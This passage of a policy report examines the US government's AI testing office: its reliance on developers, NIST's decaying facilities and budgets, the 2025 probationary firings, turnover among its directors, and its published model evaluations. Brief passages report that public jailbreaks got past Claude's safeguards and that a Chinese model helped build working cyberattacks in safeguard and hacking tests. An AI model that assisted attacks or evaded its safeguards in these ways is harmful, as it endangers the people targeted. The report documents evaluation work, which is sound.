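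This helps to explain the industry's support for the institute in Congress, which included lobbying for its funding, according to Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump*. Because of that support, a critical report could lose the institute an ally in the next budget debate as well as access to a model. The center's official role as industry's main contact in government adds to the pressure, because the role requires good relations with the companies the center examines.

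The center's motive to be lenient does not prove that it has been. The best evidence that it has not is limited. The institute reported in November 2024 that publicly known jailbreaks got past Claude's safeguards in most cases, and the center found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent, but OpenAI described those flaws itself, after it had fixed them. Outsiders would also struggle to detect leniency if the center accepted a shorter testing period, left out a test that a company disliked or kept a bad result private.

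Defenders of the center can reply that every testing body needs access to what it tests, and that standards bodies have always worked with industry, as NIST has for more than a century. Working with companies has not stopped NIST from criticizing their products. In its voluntary facial recognition tests, for example, NIST publishes even embarrassing results.

The facial recognition program, however, had many more developers to choose from. A 2019 NIST study covered 189 algorithms from 99 developers. If one developer had withdrawn, the program would have continued with the other 98, and the company might have lost customers who relied on the rankings. The center has announced agreements with only five frontier developers. If one left, the center could no longer tell the government what some of the world's most capable unreleased models can do.

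Dependence on companies is normal, but other testers have protections that the center lacks. The US government's crash-testers buy cars from ordinary dealers, so a manufacturer cannot keep a model from them once it is on sale. Drug regulators rely heavily on companies' own data, but they can refuse to approve a drug if the data are poor. The center wants to test products before they go on sale, cannot block a release, and depends on a few companies that can withdraw at will.

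Private evaluators have a more direct conflict of interest because developers may choose and pay them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse, funded by industry fees, that would accredit private auditors and assign them to models so that developers could not pick a friendly one. But the fee system would be optional, so a developer that did not want a strict auditor might stay out. The center already avoids part of this conflict because Congress funds its staff.

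## NIST's deteriorating buildings and whether they mattered

Many of the buildings on NIST's two main campuses, in Gaithersburg, Maryland, and Boulder, Colorado, date from the 1950s and 1960s. They were in poor condition long before the AI Safety Institute existed. In early 2024, journalists began to cite leaks and power cuts in the buildings as a reason to doubt that NIST could handle its new work on AI.

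### The National Academies study

Congress told NIST in its budget instructions for FY2021 to commission an independent assessment of its buildings. NIST paid the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, private nonprofit institutions that advise the government, to do the study. A committee of a dozen heard briefings from NIST, checked its project plans and cost estimates, visited both campuses and interviewed laboratory staff. It reported in February 2023, almost nine months before the Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute.

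The National Academies' *Technical Assessment of the Capital Facility Needs* (2023) found that 63 percent of NIST's research buildings and 69 percent of its other buildings fell short of the Commerce Department's standard. A building's score is the percentage of its replacement cost that remains after subtracting the cost of the repairs it needs. The standard is 90 percent for NIST's laboratories and 80 percent for its offices. A building that would cost $100 million to replace and needs $15 million of repairs scores 85 percent, which is enough for an office but not for a laboratory. The score reflects only the repairs a building needs, so a 1960s laboratory in perfect repair could pass and still be too warm or dusty for modern measurements.

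In Boulder, a leaking roof soaked an electron microscope used to study semiconductors. Repairs took six months, and then hidden corrosion started a fire that destroyed the instrument, which would cost $2.5 million to replace. Power cuts wrecked another electron microscope, worth $6 million, according to the Academies' press release, *Deficient Facilities Adversely Affect National Institute of Standards and Technology's Mission* (Blatt, 2023). NIST's facilities office counted 20 outages or surges at Boulder between August 2019 and April 2020 and estimated the losses at $9 million and 47,000 hours of researchers' time, about as much as 23 people work in a year.

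Researchers told the committee that building problems reduced their productivity by 10 to 40 percent, typically 20 percent. These figures are estimates by the staff the committee met, and NIST stood to gain from an alarming report. But physical damage, such as a burned microscope, is hard to dispute, and NIST's outside advisory panel had been warning Congress about the buildings since 2002. Taylor (2024) reported that a second National Academies panel, which examined the physics laboratories in Boulder, also found that their condition seriously hampered research.

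*Study Sounds Alarm on Decaying NIST Facilities* (Thomas, 2023) reports that Eric Dillinger, a member of the first committee, advised NIST to tell Congress that it was losing 25 percent of the capability of more than 4,000 researchers. That figure is the midpoint of the range, and it assumes that the buildings slow everyone down equally. The loss depended on how poorly a laboratory suited the work in it, so the estimate can't simply be applied to people who test software.

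The best-known figure for the repair backlog, $834 million, comes from Kent Rochford, another committee member, who gave it at a webinar covered in Federal News Network's *Leaky roofs, power outages are symptoms of deferred maintenance at NIST*. According to Nextgov's *NIST Facilities ‘Well Overdue’ for Modernization, Report Says* (2023), that sum would return the buildings to their original condition but not modernize them. The study put the backlog at $1.5 billion. In March 2026, Vanek's *NIST Facilities and Boulder Campus Wildfire Preparedness* gave a third figure, $678 million, but it covers only a first group of "mission-critical" projects, so the lower number is not evidence that NIST has reduced the backlog.

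### The repair plan and what Congress provided

The committee blamed more than 20 years of underfunding and found no evidence that NIST's facilities office had caused the problem. It endorsed, with some reservations, a plan the office had drafted. The plan would cost about $6.6 billion in total at 2022 prices.

| Purpose | Plan, each year for at least 12 years | FY2025 | FY2026 | FY2027 request |
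|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction and major renovation | $300–400 million | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Maintenance and repair | $120–150 million | $87.8 million | $128.0 million | $87.8 million |
| Total | $420–550 million | $87.8 million | $128.0 million | $87.8 million |

Vanek, NIST's acting head of management resources, described the FY2026 maintenance money as in line with the study's target. The amount is within the target range, but that range is in 2022 dollars, and the committee thought even those amounts might be much too low. The plan was based on construction prices staying flat for two years, while the industry was forecasting increases of 8 to 25 percent a year. NIST last received money for major construction in 2018.

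Routine maintenance takes about $53 million of the FY2026 money, which leaves $75 million for the backlog. NIST planned to spend $48 million of that on repairing the problems most likely to stop work. The other $27 million would go to the plant that heats and cools the Gaithersburg campus and to cooling equipment in Boulder. At $75 million a year, clearing the $678 million backlog would take nine years if nothing else broke. Under the FY2027 request, which the House committee matched, about $34 million would be left after running costs, and the same work would take 20 years.

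### Earmarks and the headline budget

NIST's construction account is much larger than what NIST gets for its own buildings, because Congress also uses it to pay for buildings at other organizations. Congress revived earmarks in FY2022, and in several years since, they have made up most of the account.

| Fiscal year | Construction account | Earmarks for outside projects | NIST's own buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
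| 2022 | $206 million | $126 million | $80 million |
| 2023 | $462 million | About $332 million | $130 million |
| 2025 | $87.8 million | Nothing | $87.8 million |
| 2026 | $385.9 million | $257.9 million | $128.0 million |
| 2027 (request) | $87.8 million | Nothing | $87.8 million |

In FY2022, NIST's construction account rose from $80 million to $206 million, but funding for NIST's own buildings did not increase. The FY2026 earmarks included a bioscience center at the University of Louisville and a research center at Washington State University, according to a blog post by the consultancy Strategic Partnerships, *NIST secures boosted $1.85B budget request under appropriations agreement*. NIST's total budget rose 60 percent in FY2026, but figures from Gates and Szakal show that it rose only 2.3 percent without earmarks.

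Earmarks also add to NIST's workload, because it has to award the money as grants and audit the projects but gets no overhead funding for doing so. Thomas reports that NIST officials told their advisory panel in February 2023 that this was straining the agency's administrative staff. One official thought earmarks generally came on top of what NIST would otherwise receive, but could still displace funding that Congress might have given to NIST's own projects. Locascio, NIST's director at the time, hoped the earmarks would at least make more members of Congress aware of the agency.

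The main danger for the center is that members of Congress may see the headline 60 percent increase and assume that NIST could easily find more money for AI testing, but NIST can't use the earmarks for that.

### Whether the buildings affected AI testing

In January 2024, Government Executive's *Can NIST get it all done?* questioned whether NIST could meet the growing demand for its work on AI. In March, the *Washington Post* connected this doubt to NIST's buildings, after interviewing more than a dozen current and former employees, Biden administration officials and others. According to a summary by the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news service, they described black mold, repeated blackouts, unreliable internet connections, leaks, floods and too few staff at an agency that now had to help make AI safe. The Federation of American Scientists' *Bringing Transparency to Federal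 R&D Infrastructure Costs* also mentions black mold at NIST, along with failing steam pipes and electricity.

These conditions were bad for NIST, but it is unclear whether they slowed the testing of AI models. The National Academies study can't settle the question because it came out before the institute existed. Most of the damage it describes was to instruments that need very stable temperature, humidity and power. For example, a quantum computing group in Boulder spent two weeks resetting an experiment after a single power glitch. Someone testing a language model can usually restart an interrupted run and lose only the unsaved answers.

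AI testers mainly need computing power, secure rooms and skilled people. They can rent computing power, or use the developer's servers when the developer hosts the model. The center's offices are in Washington and San Francisco, away from both NIST campuses.

Software testing still needs electricity and a network, however, and the study describes one case close to the center's work. In Gaithersburg's older laboratories, electricians could not safely work on the original equipment while the power was on. Annual maintenance shut down operations for a month, which stopped all of NIST's biometric testing, including its evaluations of facial recognition programs, and delayed results that police and other agencies use. Brookings later presented this testing program as the template for the institute. NIST had replaced the electrical system in one of these buildings for $7 million but still had others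 to replace.

The National Academies reported that NIST had made its facilities office responsible for the agency's computer network, including overdue repairs, without giving the office extra money. The repair plan included a new data center in Gaithersburg, as part of a $50 million parking garage, but NIST has received no major construction money since then. If the institute relied on computers or network connections on that campus, an outage could have delayed its tests. The facial recognition case makes this plausible, but it involved a different program.

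Secure rooms are harder to replace than computers because they have to meet government rules on walls, doors, wiring and access, and security officials have to approve them before anyone can use them for classified work. The need for such rooms is growing. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, discussed a classified process that the government was setting up under a 2026 order to test AI models. The Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies already have secure rooms, so a shortage at NIST would make the center more dependent on its partners but would not necessarily stop the tests.

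Biology is the part of the center's work most likely to need a good laboratory. The center's Chem/Bio team tests whether models can design molecules, and the surest way to check a design is to make the molecule and measure it. NIST's biofoundry, an automated laboratory in Gaithersburg, handles tiny amounts of biological material. Its staff told the committee that changes in temperature and humidity made research there about four times slower than expected. If the center used the biofoundry, it would face the same delays, though it could also send the work to another laboratory.

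### Recruitment, competition for money and reputation

The National Academies found that the condition of NIST's buildings made it harder to recruit and keep staff. At one Gaithersburg laboratory, unstable temperatures stopped a quantum imaging project, and two early-career researchers left in frustration. A machine learning engineer in a San Francisco office has much less reason to care about laboratory conditions in Gaithersburg, and a salary at least $100,000 below what AI companies advertise probably matters far more. But the institute had planned for its recruits to work alongside NIST's existing scientists, so it could lose useful colleagues if biologists or chemists left because of poor laboratories.

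By early 2023, leaks in NIST's headquarters building were also flooding the human resources department once or twice a year. Locascio said she had been "camping out" elsewhere since November 2022 because NIST had more or less closed the building, which normally holds around 500 people. Human resources staff can do much of their work from home, so these problems probably delayed the institute's hiring less than the two hiring freezes did.

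Repairs and AI testing compete for money indirectly. Congress funds construction and research in separate accounts, so NIST can't simply use repair money to hire testers, but the administration and Congress must first decide how to divide NIST's total between those accounts. In FY2026, Congress gave NIST's own buildings $40.2 million more than the year before, in line with the Senate Appropriations Committee's bill, while cutting NIST's own research money. The increase for buildings was four times the center's ceiling. Congress may have made these two decisions for unrelated reasons, and it does not always have to choose between repairs and AI work. For FY2025 the administration asked for more money for both AI standards and building repairs, according to the American Institute of Physics, but the full-year stopgap provided neither increase.

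The center probably helps pay the buildings' running costs. NIST charges an internal levy on research spending, and part of the proceeds pays for utilities, cleaning and similar campus services. The center's appropriation is in the research account, so the levy presumably applies to it. Each percentage point of the levy would take $100,000 a year from the center's $10 million, or a little over a quarter of the cost of one employee by IFP's figures. Those figures may already include the levy.

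The effect on the institute's reputation is the hardest to judge. Research Professional News' *AAAS 2023* (2023) reported that NIST's director told a scientific conference, a year before the *Post*'s story, that the agency's facilities were "decaying and flooding every day". Her complaint helped make the case for repairs, but it may have made NIST look like a poor place to test the most advanced software. If so, it did not deter the leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, which signed their testing agreements five months after the *Post*'s story and later asked Congress to make the institute permanent.

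## The 2025 threat to new staff and the turnover of directors

In February 2025 the new administration put the institute's staff at risk when it prepared to dismiss almost every NIST employee who was still on probation. NIST eventually dismissed far fewer people and appears to have spared the institute's staff. The institute had lost its director two weeks before the plan became public, and it has had a director of its own for only about three months since.

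### Why probation exposed the institute

Probation is a trial period at the start of a federal job. It normally lasts one year in the competitive service, the ordinary hiring system, and up to two years in the excepted service. Recently promoted employees may also be on probation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025).

An agency that wants to dismiss a permanent employee must give reasons and advance notice, and the employee can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears disputes between agencies and their staff. New employees have much less protection. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Agency's Opposition to Appellant's Amended Motion for Class Certification* (2026), a filing in a case before that board, lists the only grounds on which a probationary employee in the competitive service could appeal in early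 2025:

- discrimination over marital status
- discrimination over party politics
- a dismissal over something that happened before the appointment, if the agency skipped the required procedures

Probationary employees in the excepted service did not have even these.

Congress first made money available to the institute on 9 March 2024, so anyone it had hired from outside the government with that money was still in their first year in February 2025. Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025) described the office as "made up mostly of probationary employees". The exceptions would have been people like Tabassi, who had moved from another part of NIST. Across NIST, the plan covered about 15 percent of staff, because most scientists in its older laboratories had finished probation long before.

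The excepted service offered higher pay, but a recruit who joined through it in April 2024 could be on probation until April 2026.

In April 2025 President Trump ordered that a new employee's job end with the trial period unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping the person serves the public interest. A good tester can now lose the job because a manager forgets the paperwork or no superior is willing to sign it.

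### The plan of February 2025

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. Meyer (2025) pointed out in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* that this did not abolish the institute. NIST also had no permanent director at the time, because Locascio had left at the start of the year to run the American National Standards Institute, a private body that coordinates standards.

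Kelly left the institute on 5 February, after a year as its director. She wrote on LinkedIn that the institute's future was "bright" and its mission "vital" (Insurance Journal, *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role*, 2025). She had come from Biden's White House, so her departure after a change of party was no great surprise. The institute's staff were not invited to the following week's intergovernmental AI summit in Paris, according to Axios (2025). Vice President Vance told the summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI.

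News of the dismissals came on 19 February, a day after the Senate confirmed Lutnick as Commerce Secretary. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to cut 497 people, including 74 postdoctoral researchers and most of the staff who ran the CHIPS program, which subsidizes semiconductor factories and research. Axios wrote that the institute "is gutted", though NIST had not yet made the cuts.

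Bloomberg Government reported more cautiously that day that NIST might dismiss up to about 500 people. It said that managers had already told some of them, but that the number was not final. It also said that the institute's staff "could also face cuts". Much of the commentary that followed was closer to Axios' version, and two days later Frazier wrote of "soon-to-be former NIST staff".

### What NIST did in March

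By the end of February, the outlook for the institute had improved. Axios (2025) reported on 27 February that technical staff would probably keep their jobs, that the institute was still testing frontier models for national security risks, and that no company had withdrawn from its voluntary commitments. In early March, AIP (2025) said it was still unclear whether the 500 dismissals would go ahead.

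On 3 March the Commerce Department dismissed 73 probationary employees at NIST, about one-seventh of the number in the plan. Axios (2025) and Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) reported that 42 of them worked on CHIPS, and Axios added that none were technical staff.

| Group | Reported plan, 19 February | Reported dismissals, 3 March |
|---|---|---|
| All of NIST | 497 | 73 |
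| CHIPS program | 57 percent of the staff for factory subsidies and 67 percent of those for research | 42 people |
| Postdoctoral researchers | 74 | Apparently none |
| The institute | "Gutted" | Apparently none |

The last row is a fairly safe inference. On 4 March Axios wrote that the institute had "so far been spared", and in late May Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) still said it had narrowly escaped major cuts. NIST has not published a list of the 31 people dismissed outside the CHIPS program, so they could include one or two of the institute's administrators, but no tester seems to have been among them.

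Axios attributed the escape to opposition in Congress, support from the technology industry and the staff's technical expertise. The opposition included Republican senators, including Young, Mike Rounds and Jerry Moran. Lutnick may also have helped. At his confirmation hearing, he had called NIST "an essential hub of knowledge" and said he wanted it to write voluntary AI standards for the world to follow.

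Elon Musk was the public face of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the White House team behind the cuts, and his company xAI had an agreement with the institute. They had signed it under Biden without announcing it, and it became public only when a former Biden adviser, Ben Buchanan, mentioned it on a podcast on 4 March. Some former officials thought the agreement was a good sign for the institute's survival. It also gave Musk a conflict of interest, but there is no public evidence that he intervened for or against the institute. The center announced another agreement with xAI in May 2026.

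After the dismissals, at least five technology trade associations and policy groups expressed concern about NIST, according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOGE Hits NIST, Sparks Industry Concerns* (2025). AIP reported that the White House had told agencies to submit plans for further layoffs in March and April, and for hiring no more than one person for every four who left.

### Who came back and who resigned

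Nineteen states and the District of Columbia sued over the dismissals of probationary employees across the government. On 13 March Judge James Bredar, in Maryland, ruled that the agencies had carried out mass layoffs while claiming to dismiss people for poor performance. Federal agencies must follow separate rules for layoffs, including giving a state advance notice when at least 50 people in one unit will lose their jobs. FedScoop's *Agencies that fired 25,000 federal workers comply with court-ordered reinstatements* counted 24,813 dismissals at the agencies covered by the ruling.

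Bredar's order, which FindLaw reproduces, reinstated the employees for fourteen days. It covered NIST, according to AIP's *The Week of March 17, 2025* (2025). But the Commerce Department put its reinstated staff on paid leave, as Bloomberg Law's *Commerce Moves to Reinstate Terminated Employees Per Court Order* (2025) reported, so the people dismissed from NIST were presumably paid but did not work.

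The judge extended the protection on 1 April, but an appeals court suspended it eight days later. On 10 April the Commerce Department told the employees that their original dismissal dates applied again. In September the appeals court ended the case, ruling that the states had no right to bring it, according to Bloomberg Government's *States Lose Bid to Stop Trump Firing Probationary Workers* (2025).

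A second case, in California, helped a few of them. On 12 September 2025 Judge William Alsup ordered the Commerce Department to change the dismissal dates to 9 April 2025 or later. Some employees had been due to finish probation between late February and 9 April, so the new dates made them permanent employees with full rights of appeal. The department found 47 such people, withdrew their dismissals and offered them back pay. They could return or resign, and 37 agreed to return.

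Three of the 47 had worked at NIST. Amy Eckstine, a NIST personnel manager, stated in a declaration attached to the department's filing that one returned on 29 December 2025 and the other two negotiated resignations. She did not say which offices the three came from. NIST had offered them their jobs back nine months after dismissing them, and by then people with useful skills may well have found other work.

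Other former employees are still seeking a remedy. *Judge rules that probationary federal workers were fired illegally*, by AGU, a scientific society and one of the plaintiffs, reports that a judge ordered agencies to remove false claims of poor performance from personnel records, although most of the fired workers would not be rehired. In April 2026 an administrative judge let the Commerce Department's dismissed probationary employees challenge their dismissals as a group. The group excludes anyone who signed a deferred resignation agreement, according to Federal Worker Rights' *Department of Commerce probationary employee class action*.

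Under that program, which the administration offered across the government in early 2025, employees agreed to resign and kept their pay for some months without having to work. More people probably left the civil service through it than through the dismissals of probationary staff. Neither NIST nor the Commerce Department appears to have published how many of the institute's staff accepted, so voluntary departures remain the largest gap in what outsiders know about its losses in 2025. Figures for NIST's total staff don't help fill that gap. Meyer gave roughly 3,400 in February 2025 and Cantwell's question used the same number in March 2026, but both figures are round and may come from the same older count.

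### Whether the cuts made sense

The administration wanted a smaller federal workforce, and dismissing people on probation was the quickest way to get one because they had the weakest right to object. Dismissing everyone at the institute would have saved at most about $10 million a year, or one dollar in every 700,000 that the federal government spends. The Center for AI Policy was right to call such savings "trivial" in *CAIP Responds to Reported Mass Layoffs at NIST's AI Safety Institute* (2025). But hundreds of other small offices could make the same argument, and the government could not shrink if it exempted them all.

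Some Republicans also doubted that the institute was worth keeping. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, had blocked the bill to establish it in law in 2024. His spokesman told Axios in February 2025 that the institute rested on an "alarmist notion that AI is 'unsafe.'" On this view, losing its staff would be a gain. Frazier considered the related argument that AI would advance faster without cautious officials at NIST, and replied that NIST mostly carries out priorities that others in the administration set. Later events support him, since within six months the administration was relying on the same office to test Chinese models and look for national security risks.

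The critics' better argument was that dismissing probationary staff could remove the people with the most relevant experience. Probationary status depends on how recently someone arrived, whatever their ability. Dismissing the newest staff does limited damage in a laboratory that calibrates instruments, where a newcomer usually knows less than a colleague with twenty years' experience, but in AI testing the newest staff may be the only ones who have worked on recent frontier models. The Center for AI Policy made this point about NIST, where most of the experts on catastrophic AI risks "have only recently left the private sector". Replacing them would have meant months of federal hiring at salaries far below what companies pay.

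Chris Van Hollen, the leading Democrat on the Senate subcommittee that funds NIST, complained to Lutnick that other agencies had cited "poor performance" when dismissing people with excellent recent reviews. He urged the Commerce Department not to do the same.

Some of the warnings were exaggerated. Frazier referred to "500 AI experts" and compared them with the 205 people who earned AI doctorates in 2022. But many of the 497 people handled semiconductor subsidies, and the institute itself probably had no more than a few dozen staff.

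Frazier more plausibly suggested that AI experts who might have joined the government would "have second thoughts". Someone deciding in the spring of 2025 whether to leave a company for the institute could see that the government had nearly dismissed most of the institute's staff and had not ruled out trying again. NIST has published no figures on applications, so the number of people this deterred is unknown.

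### Four heads since 2024

The Commerce Department appears to have gone more than fourteen months without announcing a permanent successor to Kelly, and it then went through two directors in about three months.

| Head | In post | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | February 2024 to February 2025 | Left 16 days after the change of president |
| Collin Burns | Four days in April 2026 | Removed |
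| Chris Fall | Late April to July 2026 | Resigned |
| Arvind Raman (acting) | Since July 2026 | Also directs NIST |

Burns was an AI researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He started on Monday 20 April 2026, and the White House forced him out that Thursday, according to anonymous sources in a *Washington Post* report relayed by Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). Officials objected to his time at Anthropic, which had been in a bitter dispute with the administration for months. MeriTalk, also citing the *Post*, wrote that officials acted once they realized he had worked there.

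The Commerce Department described the change more mildly. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the department had picked someone else while Burns was still "in the onboarding process", and that an official thanked him for his willingness to serve. The accounts agree on most of the facts, since new officials usually spend their first days onboarding. They differ on who made the decision and why, though the department offered no alternative to the reason reported by the *Post*.

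If the *Post* is right, the removal affects recruitment for other jobs too. Most people with recent experience of frontier models got it at a handful of companies. Anthropic is one of the largest, and a candidate who has worked there now has reason to fear that the White House will object. Burns's former employer was not a secret, so the administration could have rejected him before he started work.

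His replacement, Fall, had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, Mitchell (2026) noted in *SCOOP*. Fall therefore knew how to run a federal research organization. The Energy Department is also one of the center's most important partners in testing for weapons risks.

Fall resigned three months later, and the Commerce Department confirmed it on 20 July. A spokesperson gave no reason, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026). A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a new director "in the coming weeks". The appointment may well have been temporary from the start, but that would mean the department had known since April that it would need another director and still had nobody ready in July.

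Raman, formerly dean of engineering at Purdue University, became the center's acting director while also running NIST, where he had taken office less than three weeks earlier, on 30 June. NIST (2026) announced his confirmation as its 18th director on 6 July. The agency had gone about eighteen months without a permanent director before him. ABC News reported on 8 November, sixteen weeks after Fall's resignation, that the center still had no permanent head.

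### What a vacancy changes

An acting director can generally sign the same documents as a permanent one. Many acting officials are experienced civil servants who know the work better than an outsider would, and some vacancies do little harm. The law that limits how long acting officials may serve covers only posts that need Senate confirmation, and the center's directorship does not need it. The Commerce Department could therefore appoint a director at any time without a Senate vote, but it is not required to.

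The companies' agreements held up well. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, the month Kelly left, it mentioned pre-deployment testing with the institute. In May 2026, less than two weeks after Burns's removal, the center announced agreements with three developers. A company signs with the government and mostly deals with the technical staff, so tests can continue without a director. If a company wants to delay a test or withhold access, however, someone senior has to call its leadership and insist, and an acting head who may be gone in a month has less influence. No such case is on the public record, so this is a guess.

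Vacancies probably hurt hiring more. A senior researcher considering a large pay cut will want to know who sets the priorities and whether that person will still be there in a year. A manager without a permanent superior may also hesitate to create posts the next director might not want. The center's departures and lack of open posts in autumn 2026 fit this pattern, but the unsettled budget could explain both just as well.

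The vacancies don't seem to have stopped the administration from making its large funding request for FY2027, though the center had spent most of the preceding year without a permanent head. In Congress, outsiders such as Kratsios and OpenAI supported more funding, which partly made up for the lack of a director to argue for it. But they could not supply a reliable estimate of what the center needed, which a director who had run it for two years might have had.

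Raman's two jobs could work in the center's favor, because the director of NIST largely decides how much the center gets below its ceiling, and Raman now also leads the center. But he has to represent the rest of NIST too. The FY2027 request would raise the center's budget while cutting NIST's research money, and if he argued hard for the increase, he would find it awkward to resist the cut.

In June 2025 NIST also had an acting chief financial officer, an acting chief counsel and acting heads of its facilities and standards coordination offices, according to a NIST slide (2025). The first two posts matter most to the center because the finance office prepares its budget request and lawyers review its agreements with developers. There is no sign that these vacancies delayed any particular agreement or payment.

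An office without a permanent leader may also miss new work. When the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities, it did not name the center among the agencies developing the project, according to the CNBC report that PYMNTS summarized. The work was close to what the center's cyber team does. The White House may have had good reasons to give it to others, but a permanent director could have asked for a part in it. However, the White House had nobody in charge of AI policy to ask, because David Sacks had stepped down as its AI adviser in March 2026 and the president had not replaced him.

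## What the limits meant for its credibility as a tester

A test result is credible when people who had no part in the test have good reason to believe it. For a government office that tests AI models, this depends on four things:

- Technical competence: the staff choose suitable tests and run them properly.
- Coverage and time: they examine enough models, for enough risks, for long enough.
- Independence: nobody with a stake in the result can change or suppress it.
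- Published results: outsiders can read the findings and check at least some of them.

Money matters most for how much a tester can cover and how long it can spend testing. The office was competent for its size. It did worst at publishing results, which costs little compared with running the tests.

### The published evaluations

The institute and the center have published at least nine evaluations in three years. Eight are in the table. NIST's list of the center's work also includes an evaluation of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that Z.ai released on 14 August 2026.

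| Model | What the testers examined | When |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Biology, hacking, software and AI development, safeguards | Before release on 22 October 2024; published 28 days after release |
| OpenAI o1 | Biology, hacking, software and AI development | Before release on 5 December 2024; published 13 days after release |
| Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, languages | October and November 2024, after release |
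| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | 19 benchmarks, including software engineering and hacking | Published 30 September 2025 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Capabilities compared with other models | November 2025, the month of its release |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Capabilities compared with other models | Tested in April 2026; published 1 May |
| GLM-5.2 | Hacking, software, science, mathematics, agent security, safeguards | Finished 22 days after release on 16 June 2026; published 9 days later |
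| Kimi K3 | Hacking | Published 7 days after release on 16 July 2026 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 were the only American models the institute tested before their release. In the technical report on Claude, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) said that staff first ran trial versions of each test on a practice set of tasks and read the results by hand, looking for faults that might have held the model back. They then adjusted the prompts and software before running the full tests. This preparation takes time, but a badly set up test can make a dangerous model look harmless.

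For biology, the American testers used part of LAB-Bench, a public set of 1,967 multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory research. Without software tools, Claude did much worse than human experts in every category except reading tables from research papers. With the tools, it beat the experts at interpreting and altering DNA and protein sequences, a more worrying result that a quicker test without the tools would have missed.

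To test o1's hacking ability, the institute gave it ten attempts at each of 40 public challenges. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported that o1 solved 18 of them (45 percent) at least once, while the best comparison model solved 14 (35 percent). Each score has a standard error of about 8 percentage points by the institutes' own formula, so the gap is suggestive but not conclusive. Experts from the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) also read the records of o1's attempts and judged how realistic the challenges were.

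o1 looked weaker against its rivals on the British tests than on the American ones. On 47 challenges, most of them private, it tied with the best comparison model at the "cybersecurity apprentice" level and did worse at the easier "technical non-expert" level, solving 79 percent against 90. The upgraded Claude, by contrast, had looked better on the British tests. For both models, each institute working alone would have given a different account of how the new model compared with its rivals.

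The institutes were frank about the limits of this work. They said only that they had each model for "a limited period", without giving the number of days. The version of o1 they received had trouble using software tools, so staff had to work around the problem, and they published no test of its safeguards. They also spent much less on each task than a human would have cost, so the scores may understate what the models could do. They wrote that longer, better-resourced tests would support firmer conclusions, and warned readers not to conclude from the results that either model was safe to release. They planned more extensive tests after release, but the US institute does not appear to have published any for these two models.

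According to NIST, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the Llama test to practice testing together rather than to learn about the model. They therefore chose benchmarks that were "likely saturated", meaning that leading models already scored close to the maximum.

### The reports on Chinese models

Every evaluation the office has published since January 2025 has covered Chinese models. According to GovConExec's *NIST Review*, the office compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's models lagged the American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. Measuring adoption is closer to market research than to testing, although tracking the use of foreign AI is one of the office's tasks.

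Two months later CAISI, as the center was then called, found that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. By spring 2026 DeepSeek V4 Pro had replaced it but still trailed the leading American models by about eight months, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

The center calculates such lags with item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. The method assigns each task a difficulty and each model an ability, choosing the values that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks. On the center's scale, a gain of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise an even chance to about 91 percent. The testers can then look for an earlier American model with a similar score. GLM-5.2's overall ability was close to that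 of GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and its hacking ability was close to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

These comparisons are only as good as the tasks behind them. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), all five models in the main comparison scored at least 95 percent on each of three mathematics tests, so those tests could hardly tell the models apart. The software tests were much more informative:

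| Software test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% |
| PortBench, a private test written by the center | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% |

GLM-5.2 was less than 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public test, compared with 36 points on the private one. Z.ai had claimed that its model's coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but the center's private test placed it well below the older Opus 4.6. Checking such a claim requires private questions, and the center had written some despite its small size.

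The testers also downloaded GLM-5.2, ran it on their own cloud servers, and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check they had set it up correctly. In safeguard tests, the model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests but never refused any of ten tasks that involved building a working attack. Z.ai had published no safeguard results of its own.

The Kimi K3 assessment was much faster and narrower. UK AISI and CAISI reported that the model completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models succeeded in six and seven. They acknowledged that the network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. They also scored GLM-5.2 at 24 percent on ExploitBench, a set of 41 hacking tasks, without explaining why CAISI had reported 21.4 percent six days earlier. The difference is larger than CAISI's stated standard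 error of 0.9 points, but it does not affect their conclusion that Kimi K3, at 32 percent, was better at hacking than GLM-5.2.

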